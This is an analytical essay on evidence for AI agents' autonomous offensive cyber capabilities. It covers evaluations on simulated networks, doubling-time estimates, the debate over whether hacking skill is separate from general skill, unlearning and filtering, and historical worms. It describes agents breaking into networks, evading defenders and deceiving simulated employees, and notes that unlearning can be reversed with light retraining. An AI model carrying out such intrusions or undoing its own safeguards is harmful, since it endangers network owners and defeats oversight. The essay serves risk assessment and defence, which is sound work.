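Evidence from longer tests points the other way. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Many older models had gained little from extra tokens, because they soon stalled when they lost track of their situation, could not recover from failures or planned badly. Models released around November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.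 About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per attempt.

An agent benefits from a larger budget only if it can keep its work organized over a longer run, so continued gains are indirect evidence of better planning and recovery. AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their own history, which reduced how much they had to remember themselves, but newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold. Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so equal gains require increasingly large additions to the budget.

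Irregular built *CyScenarioBench* to test for this problem, using private scenarios derived from real incidents, some with simulated employees whom the agent has to deceive. Irregular explains that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to order those tasks, choose between branches or fix their own errors. It also records when a model drifts from its goal, follows a plan that leads to a dead end or hallucinates a change in the network.

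Results on that test have since improved a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once. The two models were much closer on single tasks, where both did well. On simulated network attacks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent.

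The newer model may have completed more long scenarios because it planned better or because it made fewer slips in ordinary commands. Either could raise the success rate per step, and small gains per step compound over a long chain. In a scenario of 20 equally hard steps, raising the effective rate per step from 93.7 to 97.4 percent would raise overall success from 27 to 59 percent. Telling the two explanations apart would take a record of where each run failed, like the one Deng and colleagues made. Either way, the claim that planning failures persist whatever the model looks too strong, because the newer model completed more than twice as many long scenarios as its predecessor.

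### Networks the agent has not seen

An agent could complete The Last Ones without much ability to adapt, because AISI's experts had laid out a chain of weaknesses for it to find. The same is true of Cooling Tower, AISI's range with an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, not on its industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither range had defenders, and the agent started with network access in both.

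*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to come closer to the search that a real attacker faces. It includes 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys. In the hardest setting, six AI systems received only a starting address. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working in the company's Codex coding agent, exploited 16.1 percent of the web flaws and completed 31.7 percent of the tasks inside the networks.

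Much of the difficulty with the web applications was finding their flaws. GPT-5.5 detected 35 percent of the flaws two interactions from the front page, but only 11 percent of those six interactions away. Agents kept to the obvious pages, and when Liu and colleagues told them which pages had flaws, their success rate rose by as much as 22 percentage points.

Results also varied widely between runs. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different flaws, or 28.2 percent of the total, but it exploited 14 of them in only one run. In one attempt on a particular service, it relied on a ready-made attack tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. It had the skill both times, and its choice of method decided the outcome. This variation helps an attacker who can start again, but not one who has a single chance before somebody notices.

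Inside the networks, the agents wasted effort on machines that had no weakness. One network required the agent to take over a company wiki, find login details there, use them to enter the code repository, and discover a new flaw in one of the programs. Agents took over the wiki but failed to carry out the steps that followed. This resembles the failures to connect steps that Deng and colleagues described, though a network full of decoys also makes the next step harder to spot.

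But the agents also found real flaws that Liu and colleagues had not listed, including a previously unreported one in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program. Nobody could have prepared an agent for that specific flaw. The success rates count only listed flaws, so they leave out some of the clearest cases of adaptation. They may also be low because each task allowed at most two hours and 500 steps, and recent models often keep making progress for much longer.

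AISI planted no route through its Zero Energy range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company with sensitive research. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and software on the machines blocks suspicious activity. The agents began with a connection but no passwords, and AISI gave them only an objective.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. That result implies a true success rate of about 78 percent or higher, at 95 percent confidence. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

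The models' methods matter more here than their score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges. The behaviour involved planning, recovery and adaptation together. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues had judged that exploitation requiring creative reasoning was beyond the models of the time and that fully autonomous penetration testing was still distant. Within ten months, models were doing much of this on a simulated network.

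According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes the cyber range The Last Ones but failed every attempt at another, Zero Energy. An agent can therefore exploit a long chain of planted weaknesses and still fail on a network without them. Zero Energy is also better protected, so the comparison cannot isolate the agent's ability to adapt, but a high score on The Last Ones was a poor predictor of performance on Zero Energy.

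A mistake in the configuration of the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the task easier than AISI intended, but finding and using a mistake that the designers had overlooked is also a form of adaptation, and real networks contain plenty of mistakes. In other respects, Zero Energy was unlike most real networks. It was small, had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, and ran without a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation.

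### Networks with active defenders

Defenders change the arithmetic because they make failed attempts costly. Return to the two agents that completed 72 percent of 32-step chains, and suppose that every failed attempt now carries a 10 percent chance that someone notices and ends the intrusion. The effective rate per step becomes

$$q = p + 0.9\,(1 - p)\,r$$

The agent that gets 95 percent of steps right on the first try still completes 64 percent of chains. The agent that gets 80 percent right and repairs nearly all the rest falls to 39 percent, although the two look identical on an undefended range.

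*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested an attacking AI agent on simulated networks, first alone and then against a defending agent that secured the machines, watched for intruders and responded. Depending on the network, the attacker's success ranged from 41 to 100 percent without the defender and from 0 to 55 percent with it. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when undefended and none when defended. On a company network, the attacker still got in despite the defender, but it moved at a third of the speed and took 45 percent fewer machines.

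These effects are large, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. The researchers mostly work for two companies that sell security technology and training ranges. One set of tests lasted only 60 minutes, so a defender could get credit for stopping an attacker it had only delayed. The defending agents repaired weaknesses as well as responding to intrusions, and in one arrangement a single defender had full control of every machine, so some of the benefit may have come from ordinary maintenance done quickly. Zero Energy suggests that good maintenance alone may not stop the newer models.

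The defence also depended on general agentic competence. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one. But the smaller model then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

It is less clear how well attacking agents avoid notice. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks had antivirus software, a simulated defender, or honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal an intruder who touches them. When antivirus software removed an agent's foothold, the agent could often change its method and get back in. But agents also kept setting off honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

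In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at completing long operations but hardly better at hiding them. Its success on long scenarios more than doubled, while its score on evasion tasks was 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for the earlier model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Zero Energy leaves this open, since its protective software ran automatically and no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Until the newest models are tested on those, their completion rates should be read as applying to networks that nobody is watching, which include many real networks overnight.

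### Which of these abilities belong to hacking

Some parts of an intrusion take specialised knowledge that has little use elsewhere, such as finding a flaw in software, turning it into a working exploit and evading security tools. The evasion scores stayed flat while the others improved, which is slight evidence that evasion is a separate skill.

Planning is harder to place. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a method for scoring the difficulty of attack scenarios, planning and orchestration are one of six abilities. The others are reconnaissance, finding flaws, developing exploits, staying hidden and deceiving people. Irregular left out software engineering because it is a general skill that other tests cover. It kept planning, but treats it differently from everything else. The other five receive a score at every step, while planning gets one score for the whole operation, as the "glue"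 that turns separate tasks into one. If $s_i$ is the difficulty of step $i$ and $o$ is the planning score, the difficulty of a scenario with $n$ steps is

$$D = \frac{o}{5} + \ln\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i} - (n - 1)\right)$$

The logarithm makes the hardest steps count most. Ten steps that each score 3 combine to about 5.3 before planning is counted. Planning can add at most two points, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 10. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian state hacking group, planning adds 0.84 points, for a total of 5.4.

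That is a modest share for something that accounted for more than half of the failures Deng and colleagues examined, probably because Irregular's scale measures difficulty for people. A human expert attempting a ten-step operation finds the technical steps hard but can mostly take for granted remembering what happened yesterday. The reverse may be true of an agent. If so, a scale built on human difficulty gives too little weight to the competence that, in earlier arguments about misuse, was assumed to come from the person.

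The planning failures have little to do with hacking. Forgetting a password found earlier is the same kind of mistake as forgetting a constraint in a building project, and sticking with a route that isn't working is just as general a mistake. Deng and colleagues point out that agents have similar trouble with software engineering and navigating websites. Three of the four signals in their remedy (the remaining steps, the record of past failures and how full the memory is) would make sense for almost any long task. The fourth, the strength of the evidence, requires knowing what counts as evidence of a weakness.

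Recovery and adaptation take a mix of general competence and specialist knowledge. Any competent agent should notice that a command failed, but working out why may take a detailed understanding of how a login system behaves. The models that solved Zero Energy were general-purpose, and they worked by forming guesses and testing them, a method familiar in any laboratory. But they needed knowledge of network protocols, the inner workings of operating systems and cryptography to form sensible guesses.

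Persistence in hacking may not carry over completely to other work. AISI notes that larger budgets may not bring the same continued gains on all software engineering tasks, based on results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. One possible explanation is that hacking gives faster and clearer feedback. An agent finds out within seconds whether a stolen password opens an account, but the faults in a badly designed program may not show for months. An agent that recovers well from the first kind of failure might be much worse at recovering from the second.

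## Whether skill at attacking comes with general skill

The models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose products that people also use to write software and draft letters. They may have become good at intrusions because they got better at long technical work of every kind (the by-product hypothesis), or because their developers trained them on so many hacking exercises that they learned intrusion as a separate skill (the separate-skill hypothesis). If the by-product hypothesis is right, an AI that can attack unattended will also be capable of much else. Under the separate-skill hypothesis, somebody could build an AI that breaks into networks but is poor at nearly everything else, much as a chess program is only good at chess.

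| What to look at | By-product hypothesis predicts | Separate-skill hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over time | Attack skill rises at about the pace of general skill | The two can rise at different paces |
| A sudden jump in one model | General scores jump too | Attack scores can jump alone |
| A model specialised in hacking | It loses to the best general models | It can match or beat them |
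| Developers who are behind | They trail by about as much in both | They can trail by different amounts |
| Removing attack skill | Coding and planning suffer | Coding and planning mostly survive |

These hypotheses are two ends of a range. Between them, a model might need both general competence to plan an intrusion and specialist training for the exploits.

### How researchers estimate a time horizon

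Most of the evidence on growth uses the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR developed the method for software tasks, and Peters (2025) applied it to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*.

The researcher first needs a human time for each task. According to a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success, gave them up to eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Models then attempt the same tasks, and the researcher fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

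$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\theta$ is the model's ability, and $a$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $\log_2 t$ equals $\theta$, the model succeeds half the time, so its 50 percent horizon is $2^{\theta}$. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, at $2^{\theta - 1.39/a}$. If $a$ is 0.7, a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour has an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes.

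AISI uses the 80 percent standard for its cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. To keep old and new models comparable, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The best models' horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, form a roughly straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

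### Cyber and software horizons

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It did the same calculation with METR's software results and got 4.2 months. At those rates, the cyber horizon grows about sixfold in a year and the software horizon about sevenfold. Leaving any single model out of AISI's data moves the cyber estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the data can't distinguish the two rates.

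The by-product hypothesis predicts this, but the close match is partly luck, since AISI's estimate was 8 months as recently as November 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers another study, in which the firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and got yet another set of figures.

| Estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time |
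|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | Software | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| Peters | Cyber | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2019 to 2026 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2024 to 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | up to late 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | from late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Software | from late 2024 | 4.2 months |

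Peters and Lyptus Research used the same basic method over nearly the same years, but their long-run estimates differ by a factor of two. Peters, a software engineer working alone, estimated most of the human completion times with help from an AI model. The cyber estimates differ from one another by more than AISI's latest one differs from the software figure. The estimates are good evidence that cyber and software skills have both grown very fast, but much weaker evidence that the two have grown at the same rate.

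The two horizons also differ a lot in level. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at six-minute hacking tasks, when METR's figure for software was about an hour. In 2026, Lyptus Research put the 50 percent cyber horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about three hours, while *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue 2026) gives about 12 hours for the same model on METR's software tasks. Part of the difference comes from measurement. Peters based the human times on the fastest teams in international hacking competitions, who are much quicker than an ordinary expert, and Lyptus Research capped the number of tokens. A constant proportional gap doesn't change a doubling time, so hacking could be harder for models than programming and still improve for the same reasons.

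Later results have mostly shown the limits of the method. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above AISI's cyber trend in spring 2026. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap on tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR had a similar problem with software. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and it needed much longer ones, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. When AISI added Mythos Preview to the software data, the doubling time fell from 4.2 to 4.0 months, so software sped up slightly too. It is unclear from these tests whether cyber has since pulled ahead of software.

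### Why growing together is weak evidence

Scores on very different tests tend to rise together, which suggests a common factor behind them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, builds its Capabilities Index on this pattern. The index gives each model a single number for general capability, and an S-shaped curve for each test converts that number into an expected score. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Donahue found that a similar combined score accounted for 97.7 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons across 14 recent models.

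That looks like strong support for a single underlying ability. However, two quantities that both rise with time will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose that general skill and attack skill each climb 14 points a year. Models released over two years will differ by about 8 points (one standard deviation) simply because of their dates. Now give every model a quirk of about 1.5 points in each skill, with the quirks unrelated. The correlation between the skills is

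$$\frac{8^2}{8^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 0.97$$

One score then predicts about 93 percent of the variation in the other, even though a model that is unusually good at one skill for its general ability is no more likely to be unusually good at the other.

The timing of changes in the pace of progress has the same weakness. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the general index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons by 40 percent that October. Lyptus Research's figures show that the cyber horizon also grew faster after 2024. These changes came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Peters thinks the software and cyber curves probably reflect the same causes across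 the industry, including larger models and more computing per answer.

Skill at attacking and general skill can improve together because they share a cause, even if neither depends on the other. For example, if a developer spends a tenth of a fast-growing training budget on hacking exercises and the rest on other things, both skills will improve quickly and their curves will look alike. The developer could still drop the hacking exercises and keep everything else. The tests also overlap. An agent attacks a computer largely by writing and running code, so a cyber score partly measures coding skill.

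Models that depart from the trend are more informative. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Anthropic's models with what their general scores would predict. They have been better than expected at software engineering through most generations and worse at maths, although the shortfall in maths was under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. So training can raise skill in one subject above the rest, at least a little. Mythos Preview departs further from the trend, and does so in hacking itself.

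### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic's explanation of its model's skill at attacking closely matches the by-product hypothesis. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that the company did not explicitly train the model for these skills, and describes them as a "downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The same improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws.

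The model looked for security flaws much as a programmer tracks down an ordinary bug, which fits this account. Carlini and colleagues gave it a program and, in effect, one instruction, to find a security flaw. It typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it had a result.

Still, the account is hard to check. Carlini and colleagues did not compare Mythos Preview with a version trained on less security material, a comparison needed to show that such material made no difference. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect training. Ordinary programming data contain many security repairs and discussions of old flaws, so a model can get plenty of practice without anyone setting out to teach it hacking.

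The jump was also very uneven. Carlini and colleagues asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. On a set of open-source programs, the difference in simple crashes was far smaller. The older models caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. But Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which neither older model did.

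An uneven jump like this doesn't necessarily need its own explanation, such as special training in exploits. Building an exploit, like carrying out an attack chain, takes many steps that all have to work, so small gains at each step compound. A broad improvement in reliability can therefore look modest on simple tasks and very large on long ones.

### Whether its general scores jumped as far

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber tests, most of which measure exploit building, into a cyber version of Epoch's index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If Mythos Preview's general scores had stayed on trend, its lead on the cyber tests would be good evidence that skill at attacking is separate from general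 skill.

Mythos Preview's general scores rose faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many tests. Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the general index, and *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates scores from its published chart. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. At the earlier pace of nearly 16 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months instead of two, so the model was about four months ahead of the general trend. Anthropic's own fitted line was steeper and implies more than eight months of progress in those two, which would put the model about six and a half months ahead.

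Four to six and a half months in general skill is not clearly different from seven months in cyber, because the cyber interval runs from 3 to 13 months. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic measured its model against its own earlier models, while Epoch AI used the best models from every developer. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal tests. The writer Ramez Naam converted the internal scores to the public scale and got a smaller jump, though his conversion seems to contain errors. If the general jump was in fact much smaller, the separate-skill hypothesis would be somewhat more plausible. For now, Mythos Preview mostly seems to have improved at nearly everything at once.

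The cyber index also covers only part of what an attacker does. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a leap in building exploits but much less of a leap in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model use to search for flaws, so the increase may have come from extra searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked. Since some small open models can also recognise known flaws, finding a flaw and exploiting it may depend on general skill to different degrees.

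### A specialised model

If hacking is a separate skill, a company with modest resources should be able to train a specialist model that competes with the best general ones. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, has tried to do this. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, tested its models, alias0 and alias1, against general models.

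| Model | Cyber ranges | Cybench (harder hacking challenges) | CyberMetric (knowledge questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 50% | 31% | 89% |
| alias0 | 30% | 14% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 46% | not given |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 28% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | not given | 10% | 88% |

On the ranges, alias1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored slightly below GPT-5. There were only ten ranges, so a single one could account for a difference of ten percentage points, and several came from public collections of practice machines. On Cybench, alias1 scored slightly above GPT-5 and well below Sonnet 4.5. A specialist model from a small company was therefore roughly competitive with general models in autumn 2025, which the strong form of the by-product hypothesis would not predict.

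The difference between the two specialised models, however, is evidence that attacking does draw on general skill. Both did about equally well on the knowledge questions, yet alias1 scored more than twice as high on Cybench. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute the gain to better reasoning and planning on complex, multi-stage problems, which are general abilities. They also found that all the models with results on both kinds of test did much better on knowledge than on execution, and conclude that knowing about security doesn't imply being able to attack. A specialised model may also be built from somebody else's general model, in which case its success is little evidence that a hacker can do without general skill, because the model had plenty before it was specialised.

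### Developers who are behind

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. If they trailed by much more in hacking than in general tests, that would suggest hacking takes more than general skill. The headline figures seem to fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model trailed by about three months on general benchmarks.

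Those two figures describe different models at different dates. The cyber figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, while Raschka's is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's general index is a better comparison for its cyber index. In May 2026 the general index showed an average lag of four months, which leaves a difference of two or three months between the general and cyber lags to explain.

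Some of the apparent difference between the lags in general skill and hacking comes from measuring them in months. Epoch AI reports that the four-month general lag was also a gap of 8 points. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, closing that gap would take almost seven months. A lag in months measures the time since closed models had the same score, so it can be short even when the gap in points is large, if closed models' scores have recently jumped. Open-weight models may therefore be about as far behind in general skill as in hacking.

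The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. If a cyber index relies on less familiar tests than a general one, it will show a larger lag for reasons unrelated to hacking. A lag of that size also appears outside cyber. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

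AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* separates short tasks from long ones. In mid-2026, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on narrow cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on cyber ranges, the longer tasks. On a range called The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model could stall because it lacks the cyber skill for one step or the agentic skill to keep the operation going, and that the record of steps isn't enough to tell which. The lag was longest where planning and recovery matter most, which is slight evidence that the open-weight models lacked general agentic competence more than knowledge of hacking.

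### How easily a developer could train for it

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and hacking exercises are unusually easy to check because the model either finds the hidden piece of text or doesn't. Certain programming tools also detect mishandled memory, a common source of serious flaws, with hardly any false alarms. Carlini and colleagues used such tools to screen Opus 4.6's findings in Firefox, and all 112 reports they submitted described real flaws. A developer who wanted a model that was better at hacking could therefore generate and mark large numbers of exercises automatically.

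This makes specialised training feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone's results came from it. Ordinary programming also has automatic tests. If models improve fastest at work a computer can mark, software and hacking skills would improve quickly together, while skills that are harder to mark would improve more slowly. That would explain the similar doubling times without a single general ability or deliberate training in hacking.

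Attacks also give limited feedback along the way, even though the final result is clear. Peters notes that a chain of exploits can fail at one wrong step with little sign of why, while programming offers more chances to debug. A model rewarded only at the end of a long attack learns slowly, because early in training it almost never gets that far. Competence gained elsewhere, such as keeping track of a long programming task, would help it reach the end often enough to learn.

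### Taking the skill away

Every comparison so far relies on existing models. A better test would be to deliberately remove a model's attack skill and then measure its coding and planning. If both were intact, the strong form of the by-product hypothesis would be false. If coding declined about as much as attack skill, the separate-skill hypothesis would be hard to defend.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but doesn't remove the underlying skill. Refusals also barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models. Two more thorough methods are filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data, and unlearning, which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

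O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering of training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without documents relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, showed no loss on unrelated abilities, and did not regain the knowledge even after long retraining on dangerous text. They could still use the missing information if it was in the prompt.

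The best-known unlearning result for computer security is in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues. Their method cut a small model's score on multiple-choice questions about hacking from 44 to about 28 percent, where guessing would give 25. Its score on a broad academic test fell by only about a point, though it did worse on that test's harmless computer security questions. But Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous knowledge.

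These experiments show that developers can remove some specialist knowledge with little loss of general ability. They provide less evidence about the skill that an unattended intrusion needs, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions without carrying out a task. In the CAIBench results, Qwen3-32B scored about as well as alias1 on knowledge but solved a third as many Cybench challenges, so knowledge scores are a poor guide to skill. An agent with internet access could also look up facts that a filter had removed, just as the filtered biology models used information in their prompts.

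Cyber material is probably also harder to filter from training data than biology. Few programmers need to read about enhancing a biological virus, but a description of a software flaw usually also explains how to fix it. Removing all such descriptions would take away much of what teaches a model to write secure code. If only the most aggressive material were removed, the model could still work out much of it from what remained.

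When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber abilities while keeping the others. Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Its general score stayed on Anthropic's earlier upward trend, and Epoch AI found that the Claude models kept their advantage in software engineering. Although it rests on one cyber test, this is the most direct evidence from a leading model for the separate-skill hypothesis.

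This evidence comes from only one model, and Anthropic did not publish results for a version trained without the selective reduction. CyberGym scores were also close to their practical ceiling, which could hide an improvement. Reproducing a flaw from a description is a short, specialised task, where lost knowledge should hurt most, while a long intrusion depends more on planning and recovering from setbacks. If those abilities are general, selective reduction should lower scores less on long scenarios than on short exercises, unless the developer is willing to make the model worse at ordinary long tasks too.

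## Automated attacks that needed little general competence

Programs have broken into computers without a human operator since at least 1988, and nobody thought those programs were intelligent. This counts against the claim that an unattended intrusion requires general agentic competence. If a fairly simple program could break in unaided in the 1980s, an AI system with little ability to plan, recover or adapt might do so today. The misuse argument could then cover autonomous attacks without a premise about general capability.

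Automated attacks differ in who makes the decisions, and when. In *automation by design*, the designers decide beforehand what the program will do in each situation they expect. In *adaptation during the attack*, the system works out what to do in a situation for which nobody prepared it. Either kind can run with nobody at the keyboard, so calling an attack autonomous doesn't show which decisions the designers made in advance and which the program made during the attack.

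### Worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first worms to spread across the internet. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

Morris chose all of the worm's methods before releasing it. It could exploit flaws in two common network programs, guess passwords, and break into machines that accepted logins from certain other machines without a password. During the attack, it only had to find more machines and try each method in turn. One of its exploits worked on only one make of computer and, on another, crashed the program it was attacking. The worm could not find out why and write a version that worked.

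The worm couldn't correct its own mistakes either. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris made it ignore the answer one time in seven, in case administrators faked the answer. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt, which drew attention to the worm. A human intruder would probably have noticed the buildup and stopped it.

NotPetya, released in June 2017, was much more destructive. The American and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. From there it spread by exploiting Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched three months before, and by collecting passwords from each infected machine and trying them on others. It then made the machines' data unreadable. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the victims included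 the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

NotPetya went through several stages of an intrusion without an operator. It checked for certain antivirus programs and behaved differently when it found them, following a rule its designers had written in advance. They left open which passwords the worm would find and which machines would accept them, and it dealt with both by trying everything. It also chose victims poorly, hitting even the Russian oil company Rosneft.

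Neither worm could repair a failed step, which would normally be fatal over a long attack chain. A worm makes up for this by trying many machines. If a method works on a fraction $p$ of machines, independently, the chance of getting into at least one of $m$ machines is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

A worm that can break into only 2 percent of machines has a 98 percent chance of getting into at least one if it reaches 200. Each new victim then gives it more machines to try.

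### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The people who wrote the worms knew which flaws they were going to exploit. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which none of the competing teams knew the flaws in advance. Seven machines played in the final without human help. They received programs they had never seen, looked for flaws, built exploits to use against their rivals, and patched their own copies. The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University.

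The machines relied largely on two techniques that security researchers already used, and did not use language models. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it misbehave. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown in a set of equations and solves for a value that would bring the program to a chosen point. The designers chose these techniques in advance, along with the types of flaw to look for and the rules for deciding when to patch, and left the machines to find the particular flaws.

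The contest is stronger evidence for the objection than the worms are, because many people think of finding and exploiting unknown flaws as the clever part of hacking. It is a good reason to think that this part needs no general competence, at least when the programs are simple.

However, DARPA had made the environment very simple. The programs ran on a purpose-built operating system that offered them seven basic services, while an ordinary operating system offers hundreds. Each program was also a separate problem, so no machine had to get into a network, work out what was there and use a password from one computer to open another. Mayhem then competed against human teams in a contest that used the same simplified system, and finished last.

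### A scaffold that does the hacking

Incalmo, a more recent system, combines fixed automation with a language model. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some of them modelled on real breaches. The goal in each was to copy particular files or take control of particular machines.

The model chooses among five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, looking for information, and copying data out. It never types an ordinary command. Conventional software carries out each task using established methods and a library of known exploits. A second piece of software records everything found so far, and a third lists the routes that might lead to a target.

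With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo took at least one key asset in 37 of the 40 networks and every key asset in 9. The best earlier set-up, which gave the same model a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, took an asset in only 3. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system on a subset of ten networks, using ten different models.

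| What the model had | Networks where it took at least one key asset |
|---|---|
| A command line and an expert's prompt | 2 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the five tasks | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the records and routes | 1 to 5 fewer than with them |
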